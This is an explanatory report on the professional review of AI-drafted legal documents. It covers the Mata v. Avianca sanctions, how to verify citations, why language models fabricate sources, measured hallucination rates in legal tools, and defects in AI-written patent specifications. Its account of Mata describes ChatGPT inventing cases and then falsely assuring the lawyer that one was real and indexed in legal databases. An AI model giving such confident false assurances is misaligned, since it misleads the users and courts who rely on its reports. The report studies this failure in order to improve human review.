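# Professional Review of Legal Documents Drafted by AI: How Drafts Fail, What Checks Are Required and What the Sanctions Cases Show

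## Legal documents, their signers and the duty to check

Lawyers and people without lawyers now draft court filings, patent applications and contracts with language models, which are computer systems trained to continue text. The drafts read fluently, but some cite court decisions that do not exist or misstate real ones. Courts and professional bodies have mostly responded with the long-standing requirement of professional review, in which a person licensed to do the work checks the draft and takes responsibility for it. The best-known case in which this review failed is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023.

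### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his left knee on a 2019 flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had filed it after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability for international flights. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the two-year period.

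Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practiced for about thirty years, all in state courts. His firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, subscribed to a research service with limited access to federal cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* reconstructs what followed from the chat history and the lawyers' testimony. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and believed was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that a bankruptcy tolls the treaty's time limit, and the reply supported that position but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings (the legal points that courts decided) and more cases. ChatGPT supplied excerpts with party names, judges and detailed facts, but at least six of the cases did not exist.

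Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. He looked for the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it, but he said at the hearing that he "just never thought it could be made up." It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one, but in either case he did not tell the court at the time that his search had failed.

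Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. In *Affirmation in Opposition*, LoDuca (2023) declared under penalty of perjury that its ten pages were true and correct. He had read them for flow and grammar but had not opened any of the cited cases, and Castel found no sign that he had asked Schwartz anything about the research. They had worked together for more than twenty-five years, and LoDuca assumed that Schwartz's work was good.

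Within two weeks, Avianca's lawyers told the court in a March 15 reply that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven by name. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He won extra time by writing that he was away on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 he filed what appeared to be copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions, but these had also come from ChatGPT. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. The clerk of the appeals court named as its source confirmed that the court had not issued it.

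Castel (2023) called the affair "an unprecedented circumstance" in the May 4 *Order to Show Cause* and told LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Three weeks later, Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had replied that the case was real and was in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave the court two conflicting accounts of why he had asked.

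Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel wrote that if they had admitted what happened in March or April, "the record now would look quite different." On the same day he dismissed Mata's claim as out of time, because he read the treaty as setting a time limit that keeps running during a bankruptcy. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for decisions supporting the opposite view.

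### One citation, part by part

Lawyers cite a decision by where it appears in print. *How to Find a Case with the Citation*, a law library guide by Dingledy, uses the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). This 1954 decision begins on page 483 of volume 347 of *United States Reports*. Such a series is called a reporter, and each reporter has its own abbreviation. When lawyers rely on a specific passage, they add a second page number after the first. CWSL Law Library defines this "pincite" as the page where the reader will find the quotation or idea.

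Verification means opening each cited source, including any cited within a quotation, and confirming that it exists and supports the statement. In the Mata filing, for example, the long passage that LoDuca quoted from *Varghese* contains a shorter quotation, on why Congress adopted the Montreal Convention, credited to *El Al Israel Airlines, Ltd. v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155, 161 (1999). That citation has to be checked too.

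| Part | In the filing | What the reader opens | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case name | *El Al Israel Airlines, Ltd. v. Tseng* | Any case-law database | A real Supreme Court case |
| Reporter, volume, first page | 525 U.S. 155 | Volume 525 of *United States Reports*, or a database that accepts the number | The same case, starting on that page |
| Pincite | 161 | Page 161 | A page of the Court's opinion |
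| Quotation | Congress wanted to "modernize and unify the Warsaw Convention system" | Page 161, then the rest of the decision | No such words |
| Holding | Offered as authority on the purpose of the Montreal Convention | The opinion, read for what the Court decided | A ruling on an older treaty, the Warsaw Convention |

The checks in the first rows take a minute and are free, since CourtListener and Google Scholar both let users search by citation. Online copies also use asterisks to mark where each printed page begins, a system Vanderbilt University Library calls star pagination. The checks in the last rows require reading the cited text.

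The filing's quotation about why Congress adopted the Montreal Convention could not have come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *El Al Israel Airlines, Ltd. v. Tsui Yuan Tseng*, because the Court decided that case on January 12, 1999, and the Convention dates from May 28 of that year. A hurried keyword search might still have reassured someone, because the opinion discusses a separate instrument called Montreal Protocol No. 4. Page 161 contains the Court's holding that a passenger who cannot recover for an injury on board under the Warsaw Convention cannot recover at all. Elsewhere in the filing, LoDuca argued that the newer treaty leaves state-law remedies intact. Anyone who had opened the page to check the quotation would have found a ruling that weighed against the client.

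Other citations in the filing fail earlier in the checking process. The citation for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, leads to a page inside an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* shares its name with a real Supreme Court decision, but the filing gave the wrong court, reporter, page and year, and described a ruling on bankruptcy, which the real decision never addressed. A search by name alone would have found a case called *Zicherman*, so a checker has to confirm that the name and the citation number lead to the same document.

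These errors fall into two broad kinds. A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute, quotation or record passage that does not exist, and a misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something it does not say. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions on such errors, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for Mata. Misrepresentation is harder to catch because the source exists and a search will find it.

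Finding a case in a trusted database does not prove that it is real. Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both included the opinion's full text and linked its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

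### How a language model produces a citation

A language model learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow others. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. None of these steps requires a source. Legal citations have a rigid form and appear by the million in public text, so a model can easily produce a plausible pair of airline litigants, a volume number and a court, whether or not the case exists. People call the invented results "hallucinations". Asking the model whether a case is real sets off the same process, which is why Schwartz could not verify his cases by asking ChatGPT.

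A retrieval-augmented tool first searches a database for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages, and the user can follow a link to an actual document. Legal research companies sell such tools, and many general chatbots now search the web in a similar way. ChatGPT did not do this when Schwartz used it in early 2023. Retrieval makes a wholly invented case less likely, but it does not ensure that the search finds the right decision or that the model reports it correctly. The UNC Law Library cites tests published in 2025 in which such legal tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

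### What a signature means

Courts expect lawyers to check a document before filing it. In civil cases in US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure imposes this duty. Richmond (2025) explains the rule in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*. At least one lawyer on the case must sign every pleading, motion or other paper, and a party without a lawyer must sign personally. By presenting the paper, the signer vouches, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to gain it, and that it serves no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.

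Those words do not explicitly require the signer to open each cited case. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a lawyer short of time could argue that a spot check was enough. Mata was too extreme to test that argument. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law and that LoDuca had made no inquiry at all. Some courts, including Florida's supreme court in May 2026, have since stated the duty explicitly.

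A lawyer who signs a document cannot delegate the duty to check it. Richmond quotes a 1989 Supreme Court decision under which a lawyer, by signing, tells the court that he "personally has applied his own judgment". LoDuca's trust in a colleague of twenty-five years was therefore no defense. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot has even less excuse, because a chatbot has no license or reputation to protect. The duty also continues after filing, because a lawyer who keeps relying on a paper after learning that it is wrong is presenting it to the court again.

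The standard for sanctions under Rule 11 depends on who starts the proceedings. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and after that the court asks whether the conduct was objectively reasonable. When a judge acts alone, the lawyer gets no grace period, and federal appeals courts disagree about the standard. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind New York's federal judges, requires bad faith. Castel had started the sanctions proceedings himself, so he had to find bad faith, and much of his order concerns what the lawyers did after Avianca's reply. He noted that poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable. Under that standard, a careless lawyer who files fabricated citations but confesses at once may escape a Rule 11 penalty when the judge acts alone. The rule also tells judges to impose no more than deterrence requires. Castel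 took account of the lawyers' remorse, their clean records and the heavy publicity, and Avianca had not asked for its legal fees.

### Licensed work, and people without a lawyer

A lawyer's signature carries weight partly because a regulator can revoke the lawyer's license. States limit legal practice to people they have admitted, and in *Sperry v. Florida* (1963) the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that they have a substantial interest in regulating it. The Court did not dispute Florida's view that preparing patent applications for others is the practice of law, but it held that the state could not stop a nonlawyer who was federally registered as a patent agent from doing that work.

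Patent work has its own registration requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) provides for a register of the people who may prepare applications for others and argue them before the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The USPTO's *General Requirements Bulletin* explains that the office has to protect its proceedings from unqualified practitioners, and that an applicant gets useful service only from someone with legal, scientific and technical qualifications. Both legal and technical knowledge are needed because a patent's claims define what it protects, while its specification describes the invention and must support the claims. A reviewer who cannot follow the chemistry of an invention cannot judge whether the specification supports the claims. Candidates take a registration examination, and the USPTO's *Becoming a patent practitioner* warns that the office can also discipline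 people who represent others without authorization.

These limits apply to work done for someone else. People may conduct their own cases, and US courts call these self-represented litigants "pro se". Rule 11 expressly covers them, as does Minnesota's version (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 11. Signing of Pleadings, Motions, and Other Documents*), which requires the party's own signature. Judges have long differed over how strictly to apply the rule to them. *Pro Se Litigants*, an article from 1993, describes how some courts looked for bad faith, while others applied the objective test but made allowance for the person's situation. Self-represented litigants have no law license at risk and may not know what a reporter or a pincite is, but they can use the free databases as anyone else can.

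Using Charlotin's data, the UNC Law Library counted 1,058 US cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026 and attributed about 60% of them to people representing themselves. Those cases had no lawyer of record who could have failed to review the filing.

### From draft to consequence

Someone drafts an AI-assisted court filing, someone reviews it, and a person signs it before it enters the court's record. If it contains an error, a reader may detect or miss it, and a consequence may follow. Correcting an error before filing takes the drafter some time. After filing, the opponent pays lawyers to search for cases that do not exist, and the court repeats the search.

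Errors in patent applications and contracts can go unnoticed for longer than errors in court filings. A patent examiner may miss a claim that lacks support, and the defect may not come to light until a competitor attacks the patent years later. A private contract usually goes to no official, so the first hostile reader may be the other side's lawyer in a dispute. In litigation, the opponent has a motive to check a filing within weeks, which helps to explain why the public record of AI errors consists largely of fake cases in court filings. That record is incomplete because, as the UNC Law Library points out, it includes only errors that someone noticed and a court then wrote about.

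## How language models fabricate and misstate legal sources

### Five kinds of error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, Princeton University, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five types. Each is generally harder to notice than the one before, because the reader has to read more of the cited source to see the problem.

The crudest error is citing a case that does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a 2025 case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. Searching for the case name should reveal the error, but finding no match does not prove fabrication. Liu and colleagues searched the free database CourtListener for 27,949 citations from appeal briefs filed from 2012 to 2021 and found no match for 2,854, most of which used Westlaw's or Lexis's proprietary numbering.

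A mismatched citation pairs the name of one case with the number of another. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025) cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Anyone who looks up the number finds a real decision and has to compare the case names to catch the error.

With a wrong pincite, the case name and number match, but the cited page does not contain the passage. Liu and colleagues illustrate this type with a related fault from *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (2024), in which a lawyer left out page numbers altogether and the judge warned that the court would disregard such citations. They also found an actual wrong pincite in an appeal brief from *Gametek v. Zynga*, which predates ChatGPT. The lawyers cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision when they needed page 68. To catch a wrong pincite,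 a reader needs a copy with the printed page numbers, which only Westlaw and Lexis have for many cases.

A reader can miss a misquotation even after looking up the right case. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* (2025), the plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". Those words are not in the decision. *Chambers* does concern a court's power to punish bad faith, so a lawyer who knows the case would find the quotation plausible and would have to compare it word for word with the decision to see that it is false.

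When a draft misstates a source without quoting it, a reviewer has no exact wording to compare with the original. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that people who sue for defamation must show exactly what was said and where it came from. The *Blackwell* opinion contains nothing about that. To catch the error, someone has to read the opinion and understand what the court decided.

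*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, points out that a database lookup can catch invented cases and mismatched names, but finding the other errors requires checking the opinion itself. Those errors may also be more common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations to Colombian legal provisions from 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist, while 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim. The best model was right 90.3% of the time and the worst 23.1%. Another model did the classifying, but a three-person legal team checked a sample and agreed with its flags 91% of the time. The proportions may differ for US case law, where a citation has more parts to get wrong.

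### Why models guess

A model that writes by choosing likely words can produce a false citation, but it could also write "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that models so often guess instead because of how developers train and score them.

In the first stage of training, a model learns some things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, and others that are arbitrary, such as people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

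Their mathematical argument compares writing with judging. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and uses the model to sort them, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, apart from some small correction terms,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

A model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones will therefore write false ones. For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the things that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

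A case citation, like a birthday, can't be worked out from a name. For example, the name *Malcolm v. National Gypsum* doesn't indicate that the decision starts on page 348 of volume 995 of its reporter. A model will have seen the citation for *Brown v. Board of Education* many times, but it may have seen the citation for an ordinary appeal decision once or never.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for that answer.

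"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and an abstention earns zero. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to abstain. A high threshold would suit court filings, where an invented case usually does more damage than a missing one.

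Other researchers offer different explanations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, because a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise say "I don't know". Another explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and people prefer answers that agree with them. This may be relevant to Steven Schwartz's research in *Mata*, since he told ChatGPT which side to argue before he asked it for cases.

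Tests on legal citations are consistent with the explanation that models guess. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) drew questions from 1,000 real US opinions and asked 21 models, without search, to name the cases that the court had cited. The best model scored 6.8 out of 100. On this and similar tasks, 20 of the 21 models named a specific case in more than 94% of their failed answers instead of expressing doubt. Models told to admit uncertainty fabricated less but were not correct more often. The test probably overstates the problem somewhat, because its standard instructions told models to list citations directly and some of the cases it marked as wrong were real decisions that the court had not cited.

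### How often models invent a case

In an early study, *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked general-purpose models about real court cases and found average error rates between 58% and 82%. In one task, they gave a model a citation and a year and asked for the main holding. They labeled an answer false if the model contradicted itself on a second try, so a model that repeated the same mistake passed. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers in Westlaw. The original labels had passed 115, but only 42 were correct. These figures describe models that developers have long since replaced.

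To see whether newer models do better, Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They collected filings that contained AI errors and wrote 92 drafting prompts based on what the users might have asked for. One prompt was for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a woman should have to pay court fees, and it included the facts and an instruction to cite relevant cases. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them in CourtListener and Westlaw.

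About 25% of the GPT-3.5 citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That rise was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but GPT-5.1's rate was still only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's.

The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name did not match the number. They did not count wrong pages, misquotations or misstated holdings, so the true error rates are higher. They also found that newer models put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for the GPT-4o models. Obscure cases are harder to recall and take longer to check, but they do not easily explain the later rise in errors, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error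 rates.

All eight models were the defaults for people who used ChatGPT in a browser without paying. The description of the method does not specify whether they could search the web, which matters because a model that looks up its cases needs to guess much less. The results are best read as a record of what free chatbots produced up to the end of 2025.

The best models of late 2026 seem to invent far fewer sources, at least in Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai statutes and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Weak models that anyone can download and run still invented many.

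Applying these rates to American briefs would be risky. Statute sections are numbered in sequence, so a wrong number often still matches a real section, whereas a case citation needs a name, volume and page that all match. The best performers were also leading commercial models, which users of free chatbots may not have. The models were much better at naming sections that exist than at choosing the right ones. Even with a search tool, only 39% to 61% of the sections the best models cited were ones the court had relied on. Many of the others were related provisions, which lowered the models' grades only slightly.

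### From one citation to a whole brief

A lawyer who files a brief needs every citation in it to be real. If each citation has the same chance *p* of being fabricated, and the errors are independent, then a brief with *n* citations contains at least one fabrication with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The term in parentheses is the chance that one citation is real, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* are real. The table applies the formula to the Princeton rates, counting a citation whose name and number don't match as fabricated.

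| Error rate per citation | 5 citations | 10 citations | 20 citations | 40 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 6% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 29% | 49% | 74% | 93% |
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 76% | 94% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

At the GPT-4o error rate, more than one in five unchecked briefs with 20 citations would contain a false case. Reducing that to one brief in a hundred would require an error rate of about one in 2,000 citations. The top models in the Thai test had lower error rates than that. If their rates held for US cases, which is not a safe assumption, fewer than 1% of such briefs would contain an invented source.

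Treating errors as independent is a simplification because they tend to cluster. A model with little knowledge of an area of law may get several citations wrong in the same draft, and a model that has invented a case may then build an argument on it. The fake cases in *Mata* came in a cluster. For a given average error rate, clustering means fewer briefs contain a fabrication, but those that do contain more of them. In the most extreme case, 6.57% of briefs would contain only false citations and the others would contain none. At GPT-5.1's rate, the real share of 20-citation briefs with a fabrication should lie between that 6.57% and the 74% in the table.

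### Tools that search first

Legal research companies have advertised their retrieval-augmented tools as a way to avoid hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2025, is the source of the 17% to 33% range that the UNC Law Library cites.

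The researchers registered 202 questions before the test so they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned law that differs between places or has changed over time. Another 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers entered the questions by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that did not support what it said. A separate grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with 85.4% of the grades in a sample of 48.

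| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search. These rates are per answer, so they are not comparable with the Princeton rates, which are per citation. Longer answers have more chances to contain a mistake. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI averaged 219, which may account for part of the difference in their rates.

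The legal research tools occasionally made up text, but more often they misstated real cases. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it attributed to a court the position of the defendant, the company behind the online game *Second Life*. It also described a Nebraska court as reversing the U.S. Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case by another judge.

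Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made the rule harder to verify. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool was suppressing citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, readers would have no source to check for the claims most likely to be wrong.

Both companies objected to the study. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* quoted a LexisNexis executive, who said that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination". Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported Thomson Reuters' reply that researchers should test a product for its intended use. The criticism was fair, because the first version of the study had covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides and templates rather than case law. That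 narrow library helps explain why the tool left so many questions unanswered. But LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) explained that Thomson Reuters had turned down several requests for access to its case-law tool. Once the company granted access, the researchers tested that tool and found that it hallucinated about twice as often as the others.

Part of the disagreement is about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis later wrote that it promised only that all its linked citations were free of hallucinations, not "perfection". If that means that each link opens a real document, LexisNexis can keep its promise even when the document contradicts the answer. Magesh and colleagues consider errors of this kind potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

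LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, so the 2024 figures do not describe the current products. More recent evidence comes from general models with search tools. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models released between February and June 2026 access to web and case-law search and asked them 413 questions written by practicing US lawyers. An answer passed only if it met every requirement the lawyers had listed and its sources passed verification. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, compared with 8.7% when it had to answer in one step without tools.

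Most failures came from missing or wrong legal content, though many of the failed answers were largely right. In another 4.3% of runs, the answer met every legal requirement but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority the model had named. The models did worst when they had to reconcile multiple or conflicting authorities. More searching did not reliably help. The top model took the fewest steps, while one that averaged 112 tool calls per question passed on only 15.5%.

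Lawyers may also trust a legal database more than a chatbot. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how models behave when the right authority is missing, reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### When a real source does not support the claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that tests of legal AI should check more than whether a cited source exists and is on topic. In their example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who read the answer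 on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

Taranukhin and Shwartz say that a source "warrants" a claim only if it supports the claim, applies to the facts and the jurisdiction, is current on the relevant date and has the legal status the writer claims for it. A dissenting opinion, for example, can be real and accurately quoted, but it is not the law. They tested their grading method on 18 short answers they had written themselves. The test shows that graders can distinguish a real source from an adequate one, but it does not measure how often models confuse the two.

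Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai decisions and found that just over half cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. In one of these decisions, from 2014, the court rejected a woman's claim to a social security payment after her sister's death. The statute did not include siblings among the heirs until a 2015 amendment added them. A model given today's text would cite the correct section but wrongly predict that she should win.

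In one study, 13 models received the correct section in either its old or its current version. Where the rule itself had changed, the models scored 0.45 points out of 10 lower with the current version than with the old one. Their scores for citing the right sections, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.04 because the section number was usually the same in both versions.

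## Errors in patent applications and contracts drafted by AI

Unlike a brief, a patent application has no opponent to check it when it is filed. An examiner at the USPTO reads it, often more than a year later, and may reject claims that the description does not support. If the examiner misses a defect, the next careful reader may be a competitor whom the patent's owner has threatened to sue. A US patent generally expires 20 years after filing, so that threat can come more than a decade after drafting. Competitors can ask the USPTO to cancel a patent for an inadequate description only in the first nine months after it issues. After that they have to go to court.

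### How the parts of a patent constrain one another

A patent's claims are numbered sentences that define what it protects. The specification supports them in technical prose, and the figures show the invention's parts, each with a reference number that the specification repeats. A drafter who renames or renumbers a part in one place therefore has to change it everywhere. The specification has to show that the inventor had actually invented what the claims cover. Stanford University's *Patent disclosures in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that it also has to contain enough detail for someone skilled in the field to replicate the work. A broad claim therefore needs a broad description.

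Suppose an inventor builds a bicycle lock that recognizes a power saw by the frequency of its vibrations, so that passing trucks do not set it off. A model drafts this claim:

> A bicycle lock comprising a shackle, a vibration sensor fixed to the shackle, and an alarm that sounds when the sensor detects a cutting signature.

| Term in the claim | What the specification contains | What the figure shows | Supported? |
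|---|---|---|---|
| Shackle | A U-shaped steel bar, part 10 | Part 10 | Yes |
| Vibration sensor | An accelerometer inside the bar, part 12 | Part 12 | Yes |
| Alarm | A siren, also called part 12 | Part 14 | Yes, but with the wrong number |
| Cutting signature | No mention; the alarm sounds when vibration exceeds 2 g for three seconds | Nothing | No |

An AI-drafted patent application for a lock never explains the cutting signature, the feature that makes the lock new. The inventor's notes gave the frequencies, but the model left them out and wrote about strong vibration instead. Because the draft still reads smoothly, a reviewer has to trace each term in the claim to a passage in the specification and then compare that passage with the notes to notice the gap.

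### Why a later correction may be impossible

The applicant cannot add the frequencies after filing. Section 132 of the US Patent Act forbids amendments that introduce "new matter", meaning technical information that was not in the original application. The filing date matters because US law generally favors the first to file when two people separately invent the same thing, and because examiners judge whether an invention is new by what was public before that date. Without the ban on new matter, an applicant could file a vague idea early, wait for someone else to work out the details and then claim those details as of the earlier date.

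An applicant can still reword a claim if the original application supports the new wording. The lock's inventor could replace "a cutting signature" with "vibration exceeding 2 g for three seconds". But older locks may already work that way, and the claim would not cover a competitor's lock that detects the saw's frequency. The inventor could also copy "cutting signature" into the specification, since the original claims count as part of the application. But that would not explain how the lock recognizes such a signature.

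A new application could include the frequencies, but the added material would get the new filing date. If the USPTO had published the first application more than a year earlier, an examiner could use that publication against the new claims.

False details are also hard to remove. An applicant may correct an obvious error only if a skilled reader would see both that the text is wrong and what it should have been. The wrong part number for the alarm passes this test, because the figure shows which part is which. If the draft stated that saws vibrate below 50 cycles per second when the inventor had measured several thousand, that error would probably fail the test, because a reader might doubt the frequency without knowing what the inventor had measured.

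### Defects in AI-written specifications

*Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (Chai, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares 80 specifications written by people with 80 written by two AI tools, Eureka and MindFlowing. All three researchers work for Patsnap, which makes Eureka.

The human texts came from patents published between 2015 and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, with ten from each of eight technical fields. The researchers paired each one with an AI text by giving a tool the patent's abstract, claims, technical descriptions and figures and having it write a new specification. Each tool wrote 40 specifications. Experts then marked the defects, and the researchers calculated the average number per document.

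| Defects per document | Human | Eureka | MindFlowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk technical defects | 0.325 | 1.900 | 1.825 |
| Medium-risk technical defects | 2.050 | 1.050 | 2.275 |
| Low-risk technical defects | 1.913 | 0.475 | 0.850 |
| Breaches of drafting rules | 2.700 | 4.400 | 3.775 |
| Mismatches between figures and text | 0.139 | 1.212 | 3.410 |
| Total | 7.126 | 9.037 | 12.135 |

High-risk defects include fabricated technical details, contradictions of basic science, missing details of what the claims cover and drawing labels that do not match the text at all. The human texts had about one high-risk defect for every three documents, and the AI texts had nearly two per document. The AI texts were also shorter, especially MindFlowing's, so the gap is wider per thousand words, at about 0.06 defects for the human texts, 0.42 for Eureka and 0.66 for MindFlowing.

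Most of the high-risk AI defects were inconsistencies between sections or mismatches with the claims, even though the tools already had the claims and only had to describe the invention. People made more typing and formatting mistakes, which readers can spot and which rarely change the meaning. They also made more medium-risk errors, which include thin support for a claim, than Eureka did.

The set covers both human and AI texts, and some of its background sections described earlier technology in a way that undercut the invention's novelty. This can do lasting damage in the US, where an applicant's statement that something was already known can count against the claims.

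The study probably overstates the gap between AI drafting and ordinary practice, because it compared finished human patents with AI drafts that no lawyer had corrected. Some of the high-risk defects would not arise in a US application. They were especially common in the short section on the technical field, where texts confused an "invention" with a "utility model", a lesser type of patent that the US does not have. MindFlowing generated its text without the figures, which explains much of its poor result on them. Patsnap's interest in the outcome matters most for the comparison between the two tools. Its product had fewer defects overall but slightly more high-risk ones.

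### Drafting from an inventor's description

The tools in the Patsnap study started from finished claims, but a patent lawyer usually starts from an inventor's informal description. *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2026) tested whether models can turn such a description into a complete application. Because real descriptions are confidential, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite 9,433 granted patents in plain English. The rewrites averaged about a ninth of the patents' length. Patent professionals checked 100 of them and gave average scores of at least 9.7 out of 10 for avoiding invented content, omissions, contradictions and legal language.

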